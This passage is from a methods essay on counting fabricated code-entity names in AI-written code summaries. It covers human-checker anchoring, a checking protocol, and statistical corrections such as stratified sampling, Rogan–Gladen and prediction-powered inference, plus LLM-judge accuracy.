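The suggestions helped people find entities the system had found, but made them worse at finding those it had missed. Although that tradeoff could be fair for most purposes, it is a bad one for counting fabrications, because evaluators most need people to find the names an extractor misses. The drop for compound terms is especially worrying because phrases such as "Hub database" and "prepared statement" are also hard for extractors to identify.

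The clinicians also accepted some of the system's mistakes. The median user accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and people kept a third of the wrongly marked spans on average, including the word "sister". One person accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another 58%, but Levy and colleagues found no link between this rate and skill at the task. Flags that showed when the system was less confident made no noticeable difference. The clinicians didn't realize any of this, and all of them thought the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining concepts.

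Expertise may give some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall, but about 7% of the time they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The AI's estimate had nearly as much statistical influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, although time pressure increased everyone's reliance on it.

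In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label themes in transcripts of community conversations, with or without suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The overlap between the workers' majority labels and GPT-4's rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them.

GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Cases of one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 in 200 quotes to 19. Fabricated entities are also rare, so their measured rate could multiply just as easily if checkers see a model's suggestions.

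The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they were also asked how useful the suggestions were. Hidden test questions didn't reveal the problem, because workers failed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

Programmers should be harder to sway about whether a class exists than people are about the themes in a conversation, because programmers can search the repository, while themes are a matter of interpretation. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist more than online workers.

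There is also evidence in favor of machine suggestions:

- Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that correcting the output of an accurate grammar parser was faster than working from scratch and more consistent, with no loss of quality.
- *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes a similar result for entities in pathology reports, with two annotators, but warns that a poor tool could reduce quality.
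- *The DALPHI annotation framework & how its pre-annotations can improve annotator efficiency* (2018) tested suggested names of people and organizations that were right 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Suggestions that were right 10% of the time gave no significant help, while those that were right 90% of the time made the work feel easier.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports an opposing result for grammar, though. Annotations that people made by correcting a parser's output were of lower quality than those they made from scratch and then had someone review. Higher consistency is weak evidence that suggestions help annotators, because anchoring produces it too.

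The suggestions seem to do little harm when the tool is accurate and the goal is a large set of mostly correct labels. A check for fabricated entities has a different goal, which is to find out how often the tool is wrong. Suppose checkers adopt the program's verdict on a share w of the names it gets wrong, and judge all the others correctly. Then

measured rate = true rate + w × (program's rate − true rate).

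In the earlier example, 10 of 100 names were fabricated, and the program flagged 16, of which 8 were right. If w is 17%, like the clinicians' median for wrong labels, the human check gives a fabrication rate of 11.0% instead of the true 10%. If w is 50%, it gives 13%. The program also looks better than it is, because the people judging it have copied some of its mistakes. With w at 17%, its F1 appears to be 0.69 instead of 0.62.

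Hiding the machine's output completely would also be wasteful, since people miss things that programs find. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a sensible compromise for labeling speaker attributes in several languages. Annotators saw the model's output only after giving their own answer. This revealed examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark about food not looking vegetarian. Levy and colleagues similarly suggest having a second annotator add missing items from the machine's list. Both approaches keep a record of what people thought before they saw the machine's answer.

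### An instruction sheet for checking names

This sheet covers only whether each name exists. Checkers should record false descriptions of real entities in a separate column.

**Before the check**

1. Assign two people who know the programming language to each summary, and a third to settle disagreements.
2. Show them the summary, the code it describes, a searchable copy of the repository in the version that the model read, the documentation of its libraries, and the study's rules on entity types and spans.
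3. Hide the extractor's list, the matching results, the name of the model that wrote the summary, and the other checker's answers.
4. Run a pilot, compare the answers, and rewrite any rule that people read differently. Expect to need a second round.

**During the check**

5. Read the summary and mark every name, with its type, before searching the code. Include names written as ordinary words, such as "prepared statement".
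6. Look up each name and choose one answer:

| Answer | When to use it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | You found an entity of that name and type | The file and line, or the library page |
| Fabricated | You searched the code, the repository and the libraries, and the summary presents the entity as part of them | What you searched, and the closest real name |
| Not a code name | The word is ordinary English, such as "list" for a series of items | Nothing |
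| Cannot tell | You searched, and the evidence doesn't settle it | What would settle it |

7. Choose "cannot tell" if you can't get the code you need, as with a private library or a method that the program creates while it runs. Also choose it if the sentence has two reasonable readings and only one of them names a nonexistent entity, as with int16. Don't use it to avoid a search.
8. Save your answers. Only then open the extractor's list and the matching results, and look again at every name where they differ from yours. If you change an answer, give the reason and keep the original.

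**After the check**

9. Calculate agreement from the answers saved in step 8, before anyone discusses them or sees the machine's output. Report kappa or alpha, the agreement on "fabricated" alone, and the full table of counts.
10. Send the third person every name with conflicting answers, every name that only one checker marked, and every "cannot tell". This person should decide from the written evidence rather than by majority vote, since the checker who found something may be the only one who looked in the right place.
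11. If a disagreement comes from an unclear rule, fix the rule and recheck the earlier names it affects.
12. Report any names that are still undecided as a range. If 10 of 100 names are fabricated and 5 remain "cannot tell", the fabrication rate in that sample is between 10% and 15%.

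## Combining the automatic count with a human sample

The matching program checks every name the extractor finds, but it repeats the same mistakes however many summaries it processes. People make fewer mistakes but can check only a few hundred names in the time available. A larger sample reduces the chance error in the estimate from human checks, but not the program's systematic error.

Suppose a model writes 1,250 summaries, the extractor finds 8 code entities in each, and the program fails to match 1,500 of the 10,000 names. The unmatched share is 15%. With so many names, its 95% margin of error is only 0.7 percentage points, but the fabrication rate could still be far from 15%.

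### Four study designs

| Design | What people check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic count only | Nothing | Counts unmatched real names as fabricated and overlooks fabricated names that found a match |
| Unmatched names only | A sample of the unmatched names | Overlooks fabricated names that found a match |
| Both groups | Random samples of unmatched and matched names | Overlooks names that the extractor missed |
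| Whole summaries | Every name in a random sample of summaries | Covers few summaries, so chance error is larger |

The unmatched shares from the ETF study and DocAgent's Existence Ratio are automatic counts. A human check of only the unmatched names should catch most fabrications, but it would miss any among the matched names, as the example shows.

### The estimate from both groups

People check 300 of the unmatched names and 300 of the matched ones, chosen at random within each group. They see the names in mixed order and don't know which group a name came from.

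| Group | Names | Checked | Found fabricated | Estimated total fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 1,500 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 600 |
| Matched | 8,500 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 85 |
| Both | 10,000 | 600 | 123 | 685 |

The estimated fabrication rate is 685 out of 10,000, or 6.85%, which is less than half the automatic figure. The raw share of fabricated names among those checked, 123 of 600 or 20.5%, does not estimate the overall rate, because half of the checks went to a group containing only 15% of the names.

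Statisticians call this stratified estimation. If W is a group's share of all names, p the fabrication rate that people found in it, and n the number of names they checked, then

rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

standard error = √[W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

The standard error is 0.65 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.3 points and a 95% interval of about 5.6% to 8.1%. If people had checked 600 names drawn at random from all 10,000, the margin would have been about 2.0 points. They would have needed about 1,500 random checks to match the stratified sample's margin.

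If people had checked only unmatched names, they would have missed the 85 fabrications among the matched ones, or 12% of the total. Using all 600 checks on the unmatched group would give an estimate of 6.0% with an interval of 5.4% to 6.6%, which looks more precise but excludes 6.85%.

The stratified estimate's weakness is that the 85 rests on only three names. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual interval formula when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and the formula is less reliable for rare events even with 300. For the matched group, it gives a range of −0.1% to 2.1%, although a rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 18 to 246 fabricated names. Wilson intervals also can't go below zero. Calculating one for each group and combining the upper and lower margins separately gives an overall range of 5.9% to 8.7%. This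 asymmetric interval is preferable whenever one group has only a few fabrications.

The matched sample also has to be large enough to contain some fabrications. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had a similar problem with screening tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and it works for fabricated names too. It needs two properties of the program:

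- sensitivity (Se), which is its recall for fabricated names
- specificity (Sp), the share of real names that it matches.

If q is the unmatched share and p the true fabrication rate, then q consists of fabricated names that the program caught and real names that it failed to match:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, 600 of the 685 fabricated names are unmatched, so Se is 0.876. Of the 9,315 real names, 8,415 are matched, so Sp is 0.903. The correction gives

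p = (0.150 + 0.903 − 1) / (0.876 + 0.903 − 1) = 0.053 / 0.779 ≈ 0.068,

or 6.85% without the rounding. The two methods agree because they use the same counts, so the agreement confirms only the arithmetic.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be calculated from the estimated totals, not the raw checks. In the raw sample, 120 of 123 fabricated names were unmatched and 297 of 477 real names were matched, so the apparent sensitivity was 0.976 and the apparent specificity 0.623. Putting those values into the formula gives a fabrication rate of −38%.

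The correction is now popular for evaluations where one language model judges another's output, and the same statistics apply to a matching program. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in q. In the paper's simulations, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

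Correcting the bias widens the interval, though. The approximate variance is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of names the program judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real and fabricated names that people checked. When fabrications are rare, m₁ is small in a random sample, and a small error in Sp shifts the result considerably.

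Lee and colleagues also worked out when the corrected count is more precise than using the human labels alone. The program does best when about half the items are bad, but the share of fabricated names is usually far from half. By their formula, at a fabrication rate of 6.85%, a program with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 95% on both to improve on the human labels alone. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough to do so, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

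### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method uses the human sample to estimate the program's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, define the estimate of a rate as

estimate = program's rate on all items − (program's rate − human rate on the checked items).

Suppose people check 600 names drawn at random from all 10,000. By chance, the sample contains 100 unmatched names, 40 of them fabricated, and 500 matched names, 5 of them fabricated. The human rate is 45/600, or 7.5%. The program's rate on the same names is 100/600, or 16.7%, which is 9.2 points too high. Subtracting those 9.2 points from the program's overall rate of 15% gives a corrected estimate of 5.8%.

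The sample had slightly too many unmatched names, and the method corrected for that, but too strongly. Each extra unmatched name lowered the estimate as if it were certain to be fabricated, when only 40% of unmatched names are. A refinement called PPI++ scales the adjustment by a factor λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (program's rate on all items − program's rate on the checked items).

For a yes/no flag, the best λ is the difference between the fabrication rates of the flagged and unflagged names, apart from a small adjustment for sample size. Here that difference is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39, so the estimate is 7.5% − 0.39 × 1.67% = 6.85%. Stratified estimation with the same group rates gives the same result, as it always does for a yes/no flag.

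*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference for an average is algebraically the same as an estimator that survey statisticians described in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to their regression estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the link to survey sampling in their paper.

Poor predictions leave the result of prediction-powered inference valid, but they can make the plain version less precise than using the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) is therefore too favorable to the plain version when it says that poor predictions merely fail to improve efficiency. The plain version helps only if the program's errors vary less than the human labels do. For rare fabrications, this roughly means that the program must make fewer errors than there are fabricated names. In the example, the program makes 985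 errors (900 false flags and 85 misses) and there are only 685 fabrications, so the plain version gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

The table gives the margin for each method with 600 checks. The margins for the corrected estimates use the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), with the unmatched share of 15% treated as known.

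| Names checked | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 |
| 600 at random | Plain prediction-powered inference | 2.4 |
| 600 at random | Human labels only | 2.0 |
| 600 at random | PPI++ | 1.7 |
| 90 unmatched, 510 matched | Stratified | 1.7 |
| 300 unmatched, 300 matched | Stratified | 1.3 |
| 500 unmatched, 100 matched | Stratified | 1.8 |

The order of the corrected estimates matches the results of Chen and colleagues, who prove that plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in this setting. However, in *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that estimating λ from a small sample can lose more precision than it gains. For a net gain with normally distributed data, the correlation between the program's answers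 and the human ones has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 checks and 0.04 with 600. The correlation in the example is 0.55, so 600 checks are more than enough.

The choice of names to check matters more here than the choice of formula. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* by replaying evaluations that already had human labels. After they divided the items into ten groups by automatic score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They suggest starting by sampling each group in proportion to its size. Unequal sampling sometimes did much better, but it increased the error when it assigned too few checks to a group that only looked safe.

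The last row of the table shows this danger, because 100 matched names are too few. An even split is close to ideal in this example, since the best split, 279 unmatched names and 321 matched, reduces the margin by less than 0.01 points.

### Using one model's correction on another

An evaluator comparing several summarizing models will want to check names from one model and apply the correction to the rest. Whether this works depends on how the models differ.

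If only the fabrication rate differs, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, as Lee and colleagues show. Suppose another model fabricates 3% of its names and the program's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The program will leave 12.0% of the names unmatched, and the correction will give 3.0%. Reusing the group rates of 40% and 1% would give 5.7%, because a smaller share of the unmatched names is now fabricated. Plain prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, since the program's average error depends on the fabrication rate.

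But the program's error rates probably differ between models too, because models differ in how they write real names and in how closely their fabricated names resemble real ones. Suppose a model fabricates 6.85% of its names, as in the original example, but the program's specificity drops from 0.903 to 0.85 because of the model's writing style. The unmatched share rises to 20.0%, and the old correction then gives an estimated fabrication rate of 13.2%, almost double the true rate.

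Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme failure with real data. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with another model as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind after a Rogan–Gladen correction shared between the two models. The 95% interval for the corrected deficit was 19 to 49 points, so the wrong result looked statistically secure.

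Fiedler traces this to Youden's J, which is Se + Sp − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models.

The matching program in the example has a J of 0.78, so it magnifies mismatches far less. But fabrication rates are low, so a 5-point drop in specificity that might be tolerable when measuring an accuracy of 60% is too large when measuring a fabrication rate of 7%.

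Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, along with the difference between models. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On math questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Checking a separate sample for every model is safer. If that is too expensive, the evaluator should report the unmatched shares without converting them into fabrication rates.

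Groups within one model's summaries can differ in the same way. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing the data wherever the automatic rater's accuracy is likely to vary. Code summaries could sensibly be divided by entity type and programming language, as long as each group gets enough human checks.

### Adding the names that the extractor missed

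The 10,000 names in the example are only the ones the extractor found, so people have to read some summaries in full to find the rest.

Suppose they read 50 of the 1,250 summaries. The extractor found 400 names in these, and the readers find 40 more, of which 6 are fabricated. Since 50 summaries are one twenty-fifth of the total, the whole set should contain about 1,000 missed names, 150 of them fabricated:

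rate = (685 + 150) / (10,000 + 1,000) = 835 / 11,000 ≈ 7.6%.

The missed names add only 0.7 points to the rate, but they widen the margin from 1.3 points to about 1.6, because each of the 6 fabricated names stands for 25. The extractor in this example misses 9% of the names, which is in line with the rough estimate for GPT-4o in the ETF study. With a much better extractor, reading 50 summaries may be enough to show that missed names hardly matter.

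The same reading can also shrink the denominator, which raises the rate. If 30 of the 300 unmatched names that people checked had been ordinary words such as "list", about 150 of the 10,000 would have to come out of the denominator, and the rate would rise from the original 6.85% to 6.95%.

### Errors that cluster in a few summaries

The margins so far assume that each name is fabricated or real independently of the others. In Maharaj and colleagues' data, however, the errors clustered in 32% of the summaries, while independent errors would be expected to affect 53%.

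Clustering matters because the second name from a summary provides less new information than a name from a different summary. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ between the labels within a cluster, and the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of names checked per summary. A beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary from summary to summary, reproduces the 32% if ρ is about 0.095. With 24 labels per summary, the design effect is then about 3.2, and the true margin is about 1.8 times as wide as the simple formula suggests. This is only a rough guide for fabricated names, since most of the ETF labels concern descriptions.

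Clustering can have a larger effect. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases in which standard errors that allow for clustering are more than three times the naive ones.

In the example, 600 names drawn at random from 1,250 summaries rarely come from the same summary, so clustering hardly affects the result. If people instead read 75 whole summaries with 8 extracted names each, they still check 600 names, but the design effect is about 1.7, and the margin for a simple rate grows from 2.0 points to about 2.6.

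An evaluator who reads whole summaries should therefore treat the summary as the unit. Let summary i contain n_i names, f_i of them fabricated, and let k be the number of summaries read. If r is the pooled rate and n̄ the average number of names per summary, then

standard error = √[Σ(f_i − r × n_i)² / (k(k − 1))] / n̄.

Each term in the sum compares the number of fabrications in one summary with the number expected at the overall rate, so a summary with five fabrications counts as one large deviation rather than five separate events.

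For a design that mixes whole summaries with separately sampled names, the bootstrap is easier than a formula:

1. From the study's summaries, draw the same number at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the names and human checks that belong to each drawn summary.
3. Recalculate the fabrication rate, including the group weights.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

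If several models summarized the same code, the evaluator should draw pieces of code and keep all the models' summaries of each piece together. Some code is harder to summarize, and this pairing removes much of that variation from the comparison. The bootstrap interval can also be too narrow when people have read only a few dozen summaries or found only a few fabrications.

### Confidence scores as a guide for checkers

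A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. If models assigned lower probabilities to invented names than to real ones, an evaluator could send people the low-probability names to check and find more fabrications per hour.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested this on HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 ChatGPT-written biographies with 18,785 labeled entities, 15% of them hallucinated. The biographies are unrelated to code, and "entity" here includes ordinary phrases such as "strategic thinking". The researchers compared five scores by ROC-AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated entity above a randomly chosen correct one (0.50 for guessing).

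| Score, computed with Llama3-8B | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the words | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy (spread of the model's probabilities) | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| Likelihood weighted by relevance | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Because 15% of the entities were hallucinated, a precision of 15% to 18% is hardly better than picking at random. Claim-conditioned probability reached 100% recall by flagging practically everything. Focus did much better by scoring only keywords, adjusting for how rare each word is, and carrying over uncertainty from earlier words. Its precision and recall are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same data. They also found that some scores tend to mark names as uncertain simply because they are names, which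 is a serious drawback when every item to be checked is a name.

The results for text about code are weaker. Liu and colleagues tried 26 scores on review comments and commit messages. These included model confidence, similarity to the code and overlap with a human-written text. The best single score had a ROC-AUC of 56.6% for review comments and 61.7% for commit messages. Combining scores raised this to 69.1% and 75.3%. For commit messages, the combination worked almost as well without a human-written text to compare against, which code summaries usually lack.

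The combined detector was 82.7% accurate on review comments. Going by the study's percentages, about 81% of the comments in that test were hallucinated, so labeling every comment "hallucinated" would have been nearly as accurate. The labels also apply to whole messages, not individual names.

The same confidence score can be useful on one model's text and slightly worse than chance on another's. A score based on Llama 3.1 had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 on review comments by CCT5, a small model specialized in code changes, but only 0.48 on those by Llama 3.1 and 0.45 on those by Qwen2.5. If an evaluator sent people the names with the worst scores, they could find fabrications more effectively in one model's text than in another's.

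Confidence scores are therefore useful for dividing names into groups, but not for deciding which names to ignore. If we assume, optimistically, that Focus works as well on matched code names as on biographies, it would put about 19% of the matched names into a high-risk group with a fabrication rate of 3.4%. The rest would have a rate of 0.4%. Sampling both groups in the best proportions would reduce the overall margin only slightly, from 1.27 points to 1.18.

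The matching program's records may be a better basis for dividing the matched names. Names that matched only after the program ignored spaces or searched the whole repository are more likely to be fabricated than exact matches within the method. If 1,700 of the 8,500 matched names needed one of these looser steps, and 4% of those were fabricated compared with 0.25% of the exact matches, dividing the group this way would reduce the margin to 1.13 points. Nobody has measured these rates for code summaries, but an evaluator who logs the matching step can do so without extra work.

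### Dividing a fixed number of hours

For a given group, the best number of checks is proportional to

N × √[p(1 − p) / c],

where N is the number of names in the group, p a rough guess at its fabrication rate, and c the time per check. Large groups, uncertain groups and groups that are quick to check get more of the sample. The formula doesn't allow for the fact that opening a new summary and reading its code takes time, and that once checkers have done so, the remaining names are cheap to check. Whole summaries also contain the names that the extractor missed.

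Suppose two people each have 60 hours and check the same items. Reading a whole summary takes 20 minutes, which is less than the ETF annotators' average because these checkers judge only whether names exist. Checking one unmatched name from another summary takes 5 minutes. The table uses the numbers from the example, including the missed names, and multiplies the variance from whole summaries by 1.7 to account for clustering.

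| Time spent on whole summaries | Summaries read | Extra unmatched names | Approximate 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 45 | 540 | 2.0 |
| Half | 90 | 360 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 120 | 240 | 1.3 |
| All | 180 | 0 | 1.3 |

A reasonable rule is to spend two thirds of the hours reading whole summaries, chosen at random, and the rest checking unmatched names from other summaries. The whole summaries cover the matched and missed names, and the extra checks improve the estimate for unmatched names, where fabrications are most common. The rule still works if reading a summary takes 30 minutes. If a separate check takes 10 minutes instead of 5, it is slightly better to spend all the hours reading whole summaries.

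Evaluators should time a few summaries before fixing the split, and count those hours in the budget. They should be more careful about using early results to redirect the checks. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a pilot sample to set the quotas for 19 question-answering systems, then pooled all the labels. The estimates improved for 17 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Choosing the split in advance avoids that problem.

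Comparing models takes much more time. If the same 60 hours have to cover seven models, each gets about 17 whole summaries and 34 extra names, and the margin for each grows to about 3.5 points. That is enough to distinguish a model that fabricates 5% of its names from one that fabricates 15%, but not to rank models that are 2 points apart. An evaluator with so few hours should compare only two or three models.

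## Checking what the summary says about real entities

A model can get every name right and still describe the code wrongly. The Java method getString, which reads a value from a database result, declares that it may throw an SQLException. In data from Maharaj and colleagues, Granite-20B's summary also says that the method checks whether the ResultSet object is null and throws an SQLException if it is, but the code contains no such check. If the object were null, Java would throw a NullPointerException, so a programmer who trusted the summary would prepare for the wrong error. ResultSet and SQLException are both real names, so the mistake doesn't affect the fabrication rate.

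Another of their examples is harder to judge. A method called execute borrows a connection, jedis, from a pool. If the work fails with a JedisException, the code sets the variable success to false and then, if jedis isn't null, returns the connection with returnBrokenResource. According to CodeLlama-7B's summary, the method calls returnBrokenResource if success is false. Maharaj and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the code never checks success before making that call. But success is always false by then, so the summary's condition gives the wrong result only when jedis is null. A lenient checker might well accept the summary, even though it gives the wrong reason for the call.

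Checkers can easily agree on whether returnBrokenResource exists, but their judgment of whether a sentence describes it correctly depends on how strict they are. A rate of misdescribed entities will therefore always be more subjective than a fabrication rate.

### How ETF checks a description

ETF has a second stage for false descriptions, which runs after the matching step:

1. For each matched name, a program collects every sentence in the summary that contains it.
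2. A language model receives the name, those sentences and the code, and labels the description CORRECT, INCORRECT or IRRELEVANT.
3. For scoring, the researchers treat the model's IRRELEVANT answers as INCORRECT.
4. The framework flags the whole summary if at least one description fails.

The prompt contains no worked examples. Maharaj and colleagues tried adding some, but the longer prompt gave worse results.

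Collecting sentences by name can separate a claim from its context. In the getString summary, the sentence that contains SQLException reads "If it is, a SQLException is thrown". The previous sentence explains what "it" refers to but doesn't mention SQLException, so the model wouldn't be given it when judging that name. The previous sentence does mention ResultSet, but an exact search of the method doesn't find that name, and only matched names reach the second stage. The false null check could therefore go undetected. Giving the model the whole summary, with the sentence in question marked, would avoid the problem.

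The method also counts some mistakes more than once. CodeLlama-7B's sentence about the connection pool contains jedis, returnBrokenResource and success, so a single wrong condition can produce three INCORRECT labels. This may partly explain why errors in the ETF data cluster so heavily. To find how many mistakes a model makes, an evaluator should count false statements and record the entities involved in each.

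### Scores for summaries and for single entities

Maharaj and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier as checkers. For comparison, they also gave each model the code and the summary and asked it directly to list every wrongly described entity. The table shows macro F1.

| Checking model | Whole summaries, asked directly | Whole summaries, with ETF | Single entities, with ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
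| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The study's text also mentions 0.73 while discussing single entities, but its table of results gives that score for whole summaries.

ETF's macro F1 of 0.73 is more fairly compared with 0.41, the score of a checker that never flags anything, than with the 0.28 that GPT-4o scored when asked directly. ETF is still much better than 0.41. Annotators found hallucinations in 130 of the 411 summaries, so a checker that flagged everything would score 0.24. Mistral 7B's direct score is exactly 0.24, and its precision and recall also fit a checker that flags everything. GPT-4o's 0.28 implies that it flagged roughly 95% of the summaries. Models told to list errors apparently report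 some in almost any summary. Maharaj and colleagues noticed that the direct answers sometimes listed entities that weren't in the summary at all.

For single entities, a checker that never flagged anything would score 0.49, which Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fail to beat. GPT-4o does beat it, but the published averages hide how it performs on the rare class. Its macro precision is 0.59 and its macro recall is 0.69. If those figures cover all 9,327 pairs that people labeled CORRECT or INCORRECT, they imply approximately the following:

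| | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| False descriptions, according to people | 303 |
| Pairs that GPT-4o flagged | 665 |
| Flags that were right | 133 |

GPT-4o would have found about 44% of the false descriptions, and only one in five of its flags would have been correct. Counting its flags would have given an error rate of 7.1%, when the true rate was 3.2%.

Whole summaries are easier to check than individual entities because the verdict can be right for the wrong reason. If a summary contains a false statement about getJobID, and the checker misses it but flags a correct statement about jobName, the checker is still right that the summary contains an error, even though it misjudged both entities.

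These estimates are rough. If that many false alarms were spread evenly, with about 24 pairs per summary, they would affect about three quarters of the summaries without hallucinations. The whole-summary scores imply that only about a quarter were affected. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few summaries, or the two sets of scores cover different data.

Anyone counting entities should still ignore the 0.73. The entity figures imply a Youden's J of about 0.38, compared with 0.78 for the matching program in the earlier example. With a checker this noisy, the human labels alone would give a tighter estimate than a Rogan–Gladen correction. The model's flags are more useful for showing people where to look after they have saved their own answers.

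A newer model would probably do better, but its handling of calls to functions defined elsewhere deserves a specific test. The weaker checkers often accepted false descriptions of code with such calls because they inferred what the function did from its name. Models that write summaries make the same inference, so a checking model can repeat the writing model's mistake and approve the summary.

### How many errors involve names

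ReFEree tackles that weakness by giving the checking model the definitions of the things a function depends on, which it finds with its project graph. It then splits the summary into sentences and asks four yes-or-no questions about each one: is there an error in a name, a type or the described functionality, and is any of the content irrelevant or unsupported? The score is the share of checks that the summary passes:

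score = checks passed / (4 × number of sentences).

A five-sentence summary is given 20 checks. If one sentence contains an invented function name, the summary fails one check and scores 0.95. If that sentence also describes the code's behavior incorrectly, the summary fails a second check and scores 0.90.

The four questions come from the 300 hand-reviewed summaries, 100 by each of three models from 2024 or earlier. Bae and colleagues counted an error only if at least two of the three annotators marked it. The model they call GPT-4 was GPT-4o mini.

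| Kind of error | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama | GPT-4o mini | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 14 | 23 | 15 | 14% |
| Type | 24 | 24 | 10 | 15% |
| Functionality | 51 | 55 | 28 | 35% |
| Irrelevant or unverifiable | 39 | 52 | 36 | 33% |
| Other | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3% |
| Total | 132 | 159 | 93 | 100% |

GPT-4o mini made 30% fewer errors than Qwen2.5-Coder but one more name error. An evaluator who counted only name errors would conclude that the two models were about equally reliable.

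In a typical type error, a summary describes the Python function return_package as returning the package's name as a string, when it actually returns the module object. A name check would not detect this error because the function exists, but code that relied on the summary would break.

Some of the other labels are more debatable. One sentence labelled "irrelevant" explains that the world sets its clocks by UTC, which is true. A summary's statement that Python's inspect module retrieves a function's full argument specification is labelled a functionality error, but it reasonably describes what the code does. The 33% and 35% therefore include some material that wouldn't mislead anyone, and the 14% probably understates the share of harmful errors that involve names.

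Bae and colleagues also tested how well each question, used alone, tracks human ratings of whole summaries. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, as the checker and compared ReFEree with G-Eval, a general method in which a model gives the whole summary one score. Each figure below averages three correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement with people.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
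| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| ReFEree, names only | 0.394 | 0.318 |
| ReFEree, types only | 0.417 | 0.379 |
| ReFEree, functionality only | 0.419 | 0.391 |
| ReFEree, irrelevant content only | 0.405 | 0.352 |
| ReFEree, all four | 0.459 | 0.480 |

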